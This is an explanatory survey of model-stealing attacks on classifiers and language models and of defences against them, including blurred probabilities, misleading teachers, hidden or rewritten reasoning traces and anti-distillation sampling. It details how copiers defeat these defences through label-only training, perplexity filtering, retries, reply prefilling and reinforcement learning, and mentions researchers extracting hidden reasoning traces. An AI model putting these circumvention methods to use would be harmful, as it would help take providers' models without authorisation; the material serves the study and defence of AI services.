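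## Can a classifier's answers be blurred enough to spoil a copy?

Even if an owner hides the weights perfectly, a thief can copy the network's behaviour by training another network on its answers. The accuracy of such a copy is the query-only baseline that earlier sections used to judge defences of the weights. If the owner could make the answers poor training data, that baseline would fall and hiding the weights would give more protection.

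Researchers have proposed many ways to blur the probabilities that a classifier returns. Blurring seriously damages a copy trained directly on those probabilities, but most of the damage disappears if the thief ignores them and trains only on the top label. The owner can prevent this only by giving some customers wrong labels.

### Copying a classifier through queries

The thief distils the owner's model from its answers to his own images, which need no labels. For each image, training tries to reduce

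−(y₁ ln f₁ + y₂ ln f₂ + …),

where y₁ is the probability that the owner's model gave to class 1 and f₁ is the probability that the copy gives to it. This is the usual cross-entropy, with the owner's answers in place of true labels.

In *Prediction Poisoning* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied six image classifiers with 50,000 queries each. Their strongest attack used images from a large general collection and assumed no knowledge of the owner's training data.

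| Task | Owner's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 92.0% | 69.2% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 92.0% | 78.7% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 72.2% | 51.9% |
| Birds, 200 species (CUB200) | 80.4% | 65.1% |
| Objects, 256 classes (Caltech256) | 80.0% | 74.6% |

The copies of the last four started from public pretrained weights, as a sensible attacker's would. The queries are cheap. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) puts the price of online image classification at $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, so 50,000 would cost $50 to $500.

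### What the probabilities add to the label

Shown a 7, the digit reader gives 83 per cent to "7", 11 per cent to "1" and 4 per cent to "9". The small probabilities show which digits look alike, and a copy trained on labels needs many more images to learn this. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a defence for classifiers, cites an experiment in which destroying the pattern of probabilities among the wrong classes removed most of the benefit of distillation.

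Lee and colleagues measured how many fewer queries a copy needs when it is trained on probabilities instead of labels. On MNIST, a copy trained on probabilities for 300 examples agreed with the owner's model on 97 per cent of images. A copy trained on labels needed 19,200 examples, 64 times as many, to reach 96 per cent. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where reaching 78 per cent agreement took 4,800 queries with probabilities and 19,200 with labels.

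Returning only labels hurts a thief much less if he can make many queries. With 50,000 queries, Orekondy and colleagues found that it lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. The largest drop was 23.4 points, on the dataset of 200 bird species, where each class gets few examples and many classes look alike.

### Cutting digits from the scores

Grailoo and colleagues designed their method for networks built into chips. They assume the thief owns such a chip, knows the network's design and can query the chip freely. They first considered locking the weights with a secret key, but found no set of weights that was both small enough to lock with little overhead and important enough to stop a thief who trains a copy on the chip's answers. So they left the weights alone and cut digits from the scores just before softmax turns them into probabilities.

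Suppose the scores for three classes are 4.3, 3.6 and 1.2. Softmax would turn these into probabilities of about 65, 32 and 3 per cent. If the chip drops everything after the decimal point, the scores become 4, 3 and 1, and the probabilities become about 71, 26 and 4 per cent. The order of the classes is the same, so the customer gets the same label. But if the two highest scores are 4.3 and 4.1, both become 4, and the chip will sometimes pick the wrong class, which reduces the accuracy of the owner's model.

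The chips normally used 16 bits for each score, and Grailoo and colleagues cut this to 9, 6 or 5. Five bits allow only 32 different values. At that setting, the owner's classifier lost 1 to 7 per cent in accuracy. The copies lost at least 15 per cent on every dataset, including the simpler sets of digits and clothing, and at least 40 per cent for a fully connected network that read house numbers from photographs (SVHN). The change needs no extra circuits or time, and it slightly reduces the chip's power use.

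They also tried cutting digits from the probabilities themselves, which turned most of them into zeros. For the 7 above, keeping one decimal place leaves 0.8, 0.1 and eight zeros. Returning only the top answer, or the top three, hardly hindered copying, and copies trained on these answers were the most accurate in the test.

That last result undermines the others. A chip with truncated scores still reveals which class has the highest score, and this label is as good as before, apart from the 1 to 7 per cent of accuracy the owner gives up. A thief can keep only the label and train the kind of copy that did best. Because the blurred answer includes the label, copies that do worse with it do so because of how they are trained, not because they lack information. Grailoo and colleagues report no test of a thief who uses only the label.

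### Noise chosen to mislead

Truncation changes the probabilities without regard to what a copy would learn from them. Lee and colleagues designed a distortion, the reverse sigmoid, to teach the copy something false. If y is the true probability of a class, the service returns

α × (y − β(s(γ s⁻¹(y)) − ½)).

Here s is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and s⁻¹ is its inverse. β sets the strength of the distortion, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the results so they sum to one. The formula lowers high probabilities and raises low ones.

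With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the formula turns an image's probabilities of 90 per cent for "7", 8 per cent for "1" and 2 per cent for "9" into 0.650, 0.352 and 0.395. After rescaling, the customer sees 47, 25 and 28 per cent. The label is still "7", but a copy trained on these answers learns that the image looks more like a 9 than a 1. The thief can't simply reverse the formula, because different inputs can give the same output. For example, probabilities of 5 and 19 per cent both give about 0.36 before rescaling.

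On CIFAR-10, this defence reduced the owner's accuracy from 75 to 73 per cent and the copy's agreement with the owner's model from 82 to 40 per cent. On four of the other five datasets, the owner lost no accuracy to two decimal places. On the fifth, CIFAR-100, the owner's accuracy stayed at 43 per cent, while the copy's was 2 per cent.

Orekondy and colleagues aimed at the thief's training more directly. During training, each answer moves the copy's weights a small step. If g₇ is the direction that raises the copy's probability for "7" fastest, g₁ the one for "1" and g₉ the one for "9", the step is

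y₇g₇ + y₁g₁ + y₉g₉.

The owner controls the probabilities that a copier trains on, so he can alter them to turn the copier's training step in a worse direction. A method called MAD looks for the answer that turns the step furthest while keeping the total change in the probabilities below a limit.

Suppose the copy has two weights, with g₇ = (1, 1), g₁ = (−1, 1) and g₉ = (0, −2). The unaltered answer is 80 per cent for "7" and 10 per cent for each of the others, which gives a step of (0.7, 0.7). The owner tries mixing this answer with one that gives 100 per cent to a wrong class. Mixing two parts of the unaltered answer with one part "9" gives 53 per cent for "7", 7 per cent for "1" and 40 per cent for "9". The step becomes (0.47, −0.20), which is 68 degrees away from the original. Mixing in "1" instead turns the step by only 36 degrees. The owner therefore returns the first mixture, and the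 copy's second weight moves the wrong way.

The owner doesn't know the thief's weights, so he calculates the directions on a stand-in network. An untrained network with random weights worked best. On MNIST, the copy's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 69.8 per cent, while the owner's fell by less than one point. On the bird photographs, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 41.9 per cent, while the owner's fell by two points.

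MAD needs a separate direction for every class, so each query to a 200-class bird classifier requires 200 calculations on the stand-in network. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) reports that this increases computation and delay by several orders of magnitude. Its own method detects queries that don't resemble the owner's training data and answers them with a second network trained to give wrong answers.

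*How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) greatly reduced the computation needed to poison the thief's training steps. The owner picks a direction in which to push the copy, then uses a shortcut to calculate how far each class would push it that way. This takes about as much computation as running the stand-in three more times. He then moves probability from the least useful classes to the most useful one. In the example, if he wants to push both weights down, "9" is the most useful class and "7" the least, so he moves 30 points from "7" to "9" and returns 50, 10 and 40 per cent. The step turns by 72 degrees instead of 68, with the same total change in the probabilities as before. The full method, GRAD², pushes in the same direction on every query, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling.

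When the owner gave up one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, the copy's error rate rose from 9.0 to 16.4 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent under MAD. On the bird photographs it rose from 40.3 to 54.1 per cent. The test favoured the owner, who trained the stand-in on the thief's queries before answering them, whereas a real service receives those queries mixed with everyone else's.

Mazeika and colleagues also found MAD weaker than its designers had. For a two-point loss in the owner's accuracy, it cut the accuracy of the bird copy by 12 points, about half the 23 that Orekondy and colleagues reported, though the two tests used different networks and query images. Adaptive misinformation did even worse on CIFAR-10 when the thief's images resembled the owner's, because the detector had little to detect. It raised the copy's error rate only from 9.0 to 10.4 per cent.

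### Teachers trained to be hard to imitate

An owner can also build the distortion into the network. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, call the result a nasty teacher. They train an ordinary network first, then train a second one to reduce

cross-entropy − ω τ² × KL.

The cross-entropy term keeps the second network accurate. KL measures how far its probabilities are from those of the ordinary network, and the minus sign makes training increase that distance. ω sets the weight of the KL term. Before comparing the two networks, the method divides their scores by the temperature τ, which makes small probabilities larger and easier to compare. The trained network still gives the right class the highest score, but it also gives high scores to unrelated classes, such as "dog" for a photograph of a bird.

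The owners' networks lost between 0.02 and 2.6 points of accuracy, and the students lost much more. On CIFAR-100, the small network ShuffleNetV2 reached 71.17 per cent when trained on true labels alone, 74.24 with help from an ordinary ResNet-18 and 64.49 with help from a nasty one. MobileNetV2, another small network, fell from 73.11 per cent with the ordinary ResNet-18 to 3.45 with the nasty one.

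These students trained on the same labelled images as the teacher, so a thief with the same data could reach the 71.17 per cent without stealing anything. He would drop a teacher that made his copy worse, so the defence removes only the gain from an ordinary teacher, which was never much more than four points. A thief without labels would lose more, because he could not train a model this way on his own.

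*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) found that a thief can undo most of the damage that a nasty teacher, a classifier trained to mislead copies, does to the copy. Suppose the teacher gives scores of 20 to the right class, 18 to a false rival, and 4 and 0 to two others. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are about 61, 37, 1 and 0.4 per cent, so the copy learns that the rival is a plausible answer. At a temperature of 50, they are 30, 29, 22 and 20 per cent. The thief then averages these with the correct label to get 65, 14, 11 and 10 per cent. The right class is now well ahead, the rival scores only slightly higher than the other wrong classes, and those classes have large enough probabilities for the copy to learn from.

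Their other attack trains a new network to be accurate but as different as possible from the nasty teacher, then trains another to differ from that one, and averages the networks' outputs. The networks have false peaks in different places, so the average is closer to the ordinary teacher's answers.

MobileNetV2 reached 3.15 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 when taught by a nasty ResNet-18. The high temperature raised this to 71.01 per cent and the averaging to 71.06, compared with 72.75 from an ordinary teacher. The high temperature also worked for a thief who had the images but no labels, raising ShuffleNetV2's accuracy from 64.41 to 74.17 per cent.

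Jandial and colleagues then used a network from their own sequence as a better defence. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the ShuffleNetV2 copy's accuracy from 79.73 to 73.23 per cent, and the owner's from 94.28 to 92.99. These figures come from ordinary distillation, so they don't measure how well the new teacher would resist the two attacks that defeated the old one.

### Training on the label alone

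In the simplest attack, the thief keeps only the class with the highest probability and discards the numbers. This works against every method that keeps the top label correct. The table compares each owner's loss with the copy's, then gives the result for a thief who adapts to the defence.

| Method and test | Owner's accuracy | Copy trained on the answers as given | Copy by a thief who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
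| Score truncation (Grailoo and colleagues) | 1–7% lower at 5 bits | At least 15% lower, and at least 40% on SVHN | Not reported |
| Reverse sigmoid (Lee and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | 75% → 73% | Agreement with the owner's model 82% → 40% | 78% agreement, using labels alone |
| MAD (Orekondy and colleagues), MNIST | Less than 1 point lower | 99.1% → 69.8% | On CIFAR-10, 9 points below an undefended copy, using labels alone |
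| GRAD² (Mazeika and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | 1 point lower | 91.0% → 83.6% | Using labels alone was worse for the thief in most settings |
| Nasty teacher (Ma and colleagues), CIFAR-100 | 77.44% → 77.42% | 74.24% → 64.49% | 74.04%, with the high temperature |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that any defence that keeps the label correct is open to this attack. They see their method as useful because it forces the thief to use this attack, which takes 4 to 64 times as many queries. That is a deterrent if queries are expensive or the service limits them. At the prices they quote, though, the extra 14,400 queries on CIFAR-10 would cost only $14 to $144.

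MAD and GRAD² hold up better because they can change the label. Orekondy and colleagues also tested a version of MAD that never changes it, and a thief who used labels alone recovered nearly all of the accuracy the copy would have had without the defense. Against the full version, the thief's copy still lost nine points of accuracy. The protection that survives this attack therefore comes from wrong labels, which customers also receive.

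Random wrong labels harm customers more than they hinder copying. If a service replaces 10 per cent of its labels with random wrong ones, a customer who asks once has a 10 per cent chance of a wrong answer. A thief sees answers for thousands of similar images, and the correct label is still by far the most common among them, so training the copy largely averages out the errors. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested this on networks that classify items by their links to other items, such as the users of a social network. Its attack used only labels and a limited number of queries, and it still beat the other attacks when the owner flipped 10 per cent of the answers. MAD's errors are harder to average out because the owner chooses them to push the copy's training in the wrong direction.

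*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes another attack that needs only labels. On CIFAR-10, it got past both MAD and adaptive misinformation better than rival attacks did, in tests where the accuracy of the owner's model fell from 91.56 per cent to as low as 85.14. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) assumes that the thief gets only labels and has no real images from the owner's task. It cites theoretical work by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who argue that extraction is inevitable even when a model returns only labels and randomises some of them, because a model accurate enough to be useful must reveal information about what it has learned.

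### Cleaning up the answers

A thief who wants the probabilities can also try to repair them. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a smoothing attack, where the thief sends several slightly altered versions of each image and averages the answers. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that detects distortion and then recovers the clean answers. It can be added to any ordinary query attack.

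These repairs don't always work. Lee and colleagues gave their thief 16,670 pairs of true and distorted probabilities, far more help than a real one would get, and trained a network to recover the true values from the distorted ones. It recovered some of the lost information, but the resulting copy agreed with the owner's model on only 22 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Adding the same distortion to the copy's own output lowered agreement to 10 per cent. Orekondy and colleagues tried repeating each query, cropping and mirroring the images, and changing the copy's design or training method. None of these weakened MAD as much as using labels alone.

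Defenders have begun to test against such attacks. *QUEEN* (2024) assumes a thief who knows the defence and tries to reverse it, and counts D-DAE among the most serious threats. *Model-Guardian* (2025) addresses thieves who generate artificial images for their queries. Most earlier defences did poorly against them in its tests, so it combines a detector for such queries with deceptive answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists other defences that change the model's training, such as adding dummy classes that distort the boundaries a copy learns.

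*ADS-C* adapts a method first used on the reasoning traces of language models. For each query, the owner uses a hidden stand-in student to find which change to the probabilities would harm a copy most. The paper considers only a thief who trains on the probabilities, on the grounds that this is the strongest and most common attack when a service returns them. The results above make that assumption hard to accept, because the thief can always turn probabilities into labels.

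Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, addressed the problem of repeated queries with a noise level that the owner can set precisely. If the two highest scores are 5 and 3, and the service adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each, the two will swap places about 8 per cent of the time. More noise causes more swaps, so the owner can choose a target, such as 95 per cent agreement with the clean labels, and calculate the noise needed to reach it. Across more than thirty combinations of model and dataset, the average error of this calculation was 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

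They also prove a minimum number of repeated queries that a thief needs to recover the clean scores for one image. Averaging 100 noisy answers reduces noise of 1 to 0.1, and the proof shows that no method can avoid this kind of repetition. But this doesn't establish a minimum for building a copy, because the thief doesn't need clean scores for any particular image. He can send 10,000 different images once each and let training average out the noise across them, as it does with flipped labels.

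Oliynyk and colleagues had already reviewed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences and concluded that attackers can fool many defences, while others work only under specific conditions. *Let Them Steal* (2026) finds the same difficulty in newer defences, where stronger distortion always harms honest customers more. One method it lists leaves the answers unchanged but makes each customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives them, which adds work for everyone who sends many queries.

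### Customers who need the probabilities

Accuracy, the usual measure of the owner's loss, counts only whether the top label is right, but many customers also rely on the probability. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so 80 per cent of the images it calls a 7 with 80 per cent confidence really are 7s. A bank that reads cheques automatically might accept any digit above 60 per cent and send the rest to a clerk. With the reverse sigmoid example above, an image that should have scored 90 per cent comes back at 47, so the clerk checks it unnecessarily, although the owner's reported accuracy would be unchanged.

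Orekondy and colleagues found that on MNIST, when the reverse sigmoid changed each answer's probabilities by a total of 1.0 on average, the answers were about as uncertain as an even split between eight of the ten digits. The owner can't give honest customers a formula to undo this, because the thief, also a customer, would get it too.

Mazeika and colleagues treat the total change as a harm in itself, and in their results stronger protection required larger changes. On CIFAR-10, an average total change of 0.1 raised the copy's error rate from 9.0 to only 9.5 per cent, which would make little difference to a thief. A change of 0.5 raised it to 15.5 per cent, but a change that large can take 25 points from the correct class, so an answer of 95 per cent could become 70. They also object to withholding probabilities, which they consider harmful to customers and to outsiders who want to examine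 the models. In 2022 the language-model services of OpenAI and AI21 Studio returned only 2 and 0.03 per cent of the probabilities, respectively.

Adaptive misinformation leaves most customers unaffected but serves a few very badly. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the defense's detector sometimes mistakes honest queries for theft, and those customers receive deliberately wrong answers. These customers have unusual images and may most need reliable answers.

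If customers need only a label, the owner can return only the label, as all 24 Android apps checked by Zhang and colleagues did. This takes no computation, gives nobody a false probability and leaves a thief with the same labels he could get from blurred answers. Blurring is therefore mainly useful to services whose customers want probabilities but don't need them to be accurate.

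## Can a language model's written answers be made hard to learn from?

A classifier's owner can return only a label, which is enough for many customers, but a language model's customers pay for the text, and a copier can train on that same text. Owners have tried hiding the model's reasoning or altering it so that a copier learns less from it. Both measures hold back a copier who trains once on the unaltered output. They do much less against one who cleans the text, queries the model again or continues training afterwards, unless the owner degrades the answers so much that they also become worse for paying users.

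A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. The copier trains his student to give each token of the finished text a high probability. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write the quantity that this training reduces as

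−Σ log P(token | the question and all earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over every token of every answer. Suppose the student gives the three tokens of "x = 4" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. They add 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30 to the sum, so training works hardest on the "4", which the student did not expect. An answer of 500 tokens gives the student 500 corrections of this kind, while a classifier's label gives one.

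Withholding the probabilities therefore achieves little, because the copier can still train on the text. Many providers already restrict the probabilities, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

### Who is copying whom?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models. Its statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that month, including one example from Google,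 cited by Lawfare, of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. A White House memo made similar accusations in April, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies accuse the companies of sending millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models and obtaining billions of tokens. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

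The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique, and Anthropic writes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about fake accounts, resold access and broken terms of service. The line between legitimate and illegitimate distillation is hard to draw, and Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins. DeepSeek had also faced the accusation in early 2025. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accusation drew a rebuttal and then resurfaced.

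The accusers hold most of the evidence, such as account records and payment details, so outsiders can't easily check it. Request counts show how much text a laboratory collected, but not how much its models gained from it.

### Hiding the reasoning

The simplest defence is to withhold the reasoning trace, which shows a student model how to break a problem down. OpenAI shows users only a summary of the traces of its o-series models, and Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4. Anthropic also shortens what its model writes between actions when it works as an agent, such as when editing a program. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is, a smaller model briefly paraphrases these passages if they are between 50 and 500 tokens long. Libon and colleagues describe how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, slips definitions of invented tools into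 some sessions, a measure revealed by leaked source code.

Anthropic tested the summaries and paraphrases by training base models on transcripts from its live service. According to rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the copies' gains on coding and hacking tests, but the results on biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

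Summaries can also leave out a step that a user wanted to check, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which summaries added claims that were not in the original text. But summaries can stop a model from revealing passwords that it memorised in training.

Javaheri and colleagues found that a copier can recover most of what a summary hides by continuing with reinforcement learning. In this training, the student attempts a question many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. This needs no teacher, but it can't reinforce a solution that never appears. Suppose the student solves a problem in 0.1 per cent of its attempts. It then has a 6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If distillation raises its success rate to 5 per cent, that chance becomes 96 per cent. The copied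 text therefore only has to make the student good enough to succeed occasionally.

Their first test used open models, so they could compare summaries with the full traces. The teacher was a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, with 3 billion. Another model summarised the teacher's traces, keeping the key results but not the full derivations. A small public model then expanded the summaries and final answers into full-length traces, which only had to be useful for training, not match the originals. After distillation, the student trained on the expanded traces did worse than one trained on the originals, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no difference between them.

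They repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they obtained full hidden traces by a method they reported to the companies, and the two kinds of student again ended up about equal. For Gemini, they had no full traces to compare with.

This is consistent with Anthropic's measurements, because Anthropic tested its copies straight after distillation. A serious competitor would probably keep training its copy. DeepSeek has described training its own model with three rounds of distillation followed by reinforcement learning, and in tests by Javaheri and colleagues the combination beat either method alone. But the students in those tests had at most 3 billion weights and learned only mathematics, where a program can check every answer. Summaries may protect better in work such as legal advice, where a copier has no easy way to tell a good answer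 from a bad one.

### Choosing words that teach badly

Antidistillation sampling, the method of Savani and colleagues, leaves the trace visible and changes how the model draws each token. Normally the model draws token x with a probability proportional to exp(log p(x)/τ), where p(x) is its own probability for x and τ, the temperature, sets how often it departs from the likeliest choice. The method adds a second term:

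probability of x ∝ exp(log p(x)/τ + λΔ(x)).

Δ(x) estimates how much worse a student would become by learning x at this point, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

The owner doesn't know which student model the copier will train, so he estimates Δ on a small public model, the proxy. Measuring Δ directly would mean training the proxy for one step on each possible next token and testing it on a large set of problems each time. That would take thousands of training steps and tests for every token the owner's model writes.

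Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. Let g be the change to the proxy's weights that raises its error on the test problems fastest. For a very small training step, the effect of learning x on the error is the inner product of g with the change that raises the probability of x fastest. An inner product is the same in either order. So the owner can push the proxy once, by a tiny amount ε in the direction g, and look at how the probability of x changes:

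Δ(x) = (log p_worse(x) − log p_proxy(x)) / ε.

Any token that the worsened proxy makes more likely would make a student worse. The owner calculates g once and saves both versions of the proxy. Running each version once then gives Δ for the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the proxy gives the word "then" a probability of 0.2000 and its worsened copy gives it 0.2001. With ε = 0.0001, the value Savani and colleagues used, Δ is about 5. Suppose the model's own probabilities are 30 per cent for "then", 60 per cent for a second word with Δ = −5, and 10 per cent for a third word with Δ = 10. At τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, these become 44, 32 and 24 per cent, so the third word appears more than twice as often as before.

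The main test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the teacher was still right 70 per cent of the time, the student did worse after training on the teacher's traces than it had before. Raising the sampling temperature alone had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

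But this teacher normally scores about 89 per cent, so at 70 per cent an honest user would see wrong answers rise from one in nine to three in ten. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any provider would accept even a 10 per cent loss. The defence also needs the proxy at every step. In one comparison, it increased the time for a batch of answers from 25.8 seconds to 89.2 seconds and roughly doubled the memory needed.

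### Training the model to teach badly

Defensive output generation (DOGe), a 2025 method, retrains the model's last layer so that its ordinary answers hinder a student trained on them. This avoids the proxy at run time, but Ma and colleagues point out that the owner can't adjust the strength of the protection without retraining. Hartman and colleagues found DOGe's traces hard to follow because they change topic abruptly or repeat the same point in other words. They also expect that training the layer on a narrow set of problems would make the model lose other skills.

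*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* presents CALA, a method that freezes the model and trains only a small adapter. The adapter produces a correction to the model's score for each token. The service multiplies this correction by δ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the score. The owner can weaken the defence at any time by lowering δ, or switch it off by setting δ to 0.

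The adapter's training has two aims that often conflict. One update, u, keeps the model close to its original word choices. Another, a, moves it towards the words that a slightly worsened proxy prefers. Adding them with a fixed weight might let u cancel a. The method instead uses u + λa, with

λ = max(0, κ − (u·a)/(a·a)),

where κ is a minimum that the owner sets. Suppose κ is 1. If u already goes 0.4 of the way along a, then λ is 0.6. If u goes 0.5 in the opposite direction, λ is 1.5. In both cases the combined update moves the full distance along a. (Here λ is a weight in training, not the strength setting of antidistillation sampling.)

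The table compares CALA with antidistillation sampling (ADS) on GSM8K at closely matched teacher accuracies. The last two columns show the results after the copier discarded the 20 per cent of traces with the highest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

| Teacher's accuracy (CALA / ADS) | Copy under CALA | Copy under ADS | Copy under CALA, after filtering | Copy under ADS, after filtering |
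|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7% / 89.7% | 55.5% | 61.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| 83.5% / 84.0% | 50.8% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
| 79.2% / 78.9% | 47.3% | 50.4% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| 65.1% / 64.8% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 44.6% | 41.3% |

Without filtering, CALA does better than ADS at every level, by three to six points. It is also faster, taking 31.5 seconds for the batch that took ADS 89.2. But strengthening CALA hurts the teacher more than the copy. Between the first row and the third, the teacher lost 10.5 points, while the copy lost 8.2, or 4.6 if the copier filtered. At the strongest setting, filtering recovered more than ten points for the copier and left CALA weaker than ADS.

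### Editing the finished trace

An owner can also alter the trace after the model has finished its work. Ma and colleagues had a second, larger model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite each trace under an instruction to make it a poor training example while keeping the answer correct. They searched automatically for the best instruction. A language model proposed several, and the researchers trained small proxy students on the rewritten traces. They scored each instruction by how much less accurate these students were than students trained on the original traces. The language model then used the scores to propose new instructions.

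The best instruction reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, leaving it below 20 per cent on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. More capable students lost more accuracy, which Ma and colleagues attribute to their learning the corrupted patterns better. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 per cent on GSM8K and 22 per cent on MATH.

That rise came from the rewriter, which corrected the teacher's mistakes. The teacher has 7 billion weights and the rewriter about 120 billion. A user who could afford the rewriter would get better answers by asking it directly. A company protecting its strongest model has no stronger one to do the rewriting, so it should expect the teacher's accuracy to stay the same at best. It would also have to run a second model on every answer.

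TARS, a method from Hartman and colleagues, deletes up to k sentences from a trace and leaves the final answer in place. It targets thought anchors, which earlier research had identified as sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace, such as a plan or a remark that something has gone wrong. TARS finds them by looking for attention heads in the model that repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences. It removes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks.

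The student learned less as more sentences were removed, and a comparison with random deletions showed that the choice of sentence mattered. A language model also judged the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness.

| Treatment of the trace | Teacher's accuracy, MATH | Judge's score, MATH | Teacher's accuracy, GSM8K | Judge's score, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 4.62 | 88.9% | 4.89 |
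| ADS, λ = 0.08 | 53.8% | 4.44 | 38.6% | 3.04 |
| ADS, λ = 0.18 | 40.2% | 2.97 | 11.4% | 1.35 |
| TARS, 5 sentences removed | 54.7% | 4.34 | 88.9% | 4.68 |
| TARS, 10 removed | 54.7% | 4.05 | 88.9% | 3.12 |
| TARS, 30 removed | 54.7% | 2.56 | 88.9% | 1.06 |

Accuracy stays constant under TARS by construction, because TARS deletes sentences only after the model has answered. The damage appears in the judge's score. On the short GSM8K traces, the settings that protect best remove 30 sentences, which leaves almost nothing worth reading. The comparison also favours TARS. With the same teacher and proxy, Libon and colleagues measured a teacher accuracy of at least 70 per cent on GSM8K for ADS at every λ up to 0.107, nearly twice the 38.6 per cent in this comparison at λ = 0.08.

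Hartman and colleagues designed TARS to be hard to detect, but how detectable it is depends on the detector. On MATH, its traces stayed closer in meaning to the originals than those of ADS, but their perplexity was 1.2 to 2.8 times that of the originals, compared with at most 1.07 times for ADS. The perplexity gap between the two methods was wider on GSM8K. A copier who filters by perplexity, as in the CALA test, might therefore spot TARS more easily than ADS.

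### A copier who adapts

In the original tests of ADS, the copier asked each question once and trained on the unedited answer. Libon and colleagues relaxed these conditions one step at a time, using the same models and 5,231 questions from GSM8K. ADS often makes the teacher repeat itself, so they first deleted the repeated passages, which requires no extra queries or knowledge of the defence. This alone raised the student above its untrained level at every setting where the teacher's accuracy stayed at or above 70 per cent.

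They then let the copier ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. That budget could seem arbitrary, so they also set one based on how much the defence harms honest users. If the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time, an honest user needs about 1.43 attempts per correct answer. A copier who makes the same number of attempts per question can send about 7,470 queries for the 5,231 questions. On that budget, the student recovered almost fully at the stronger settings. The more the defence degrades the answers, the more often a copier can retry without standing out from honest users.

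Some services let the customer write the first words of the model's reply. Supplying one harmless word added about five points to the student's accuracy, because the rest of the reply became less noisy. Anthropic has removed this feature from its recent models, while DeepSeek still offers it.

Reinforcement learning works against ADS too. Javaheri and colleagues tested a very small student, with half a billion weights, against three strengths of ADS that cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. The students were visibly damaged after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two weaker settings performed almost as well as a student trained on clean traces and better than one that had never copied anything. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and it also made the teacher useless to customers.

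Rewritten and shortened traces have held up better against the few attacks that researchers have tried. Ma and colleagues ran their traces through a paraphrasing program before training, and the student did even worse because the program broke up the layout of the reasoning. The student also did worse when training put more weight on the most informative steps. For TARS, Hartman and colleagues considered a copier who asks four times and keeps the longest reply, but this didn't help the copier either. These tests are mild, and a paraphraser that breaks up the layout would probably harm a clean trace as well. A more natural attack would be to have a capable language model check and repair each step, much as the small expander rebuilt traces from summaries. Researchers have not yet tested CALA against paraphrasing.

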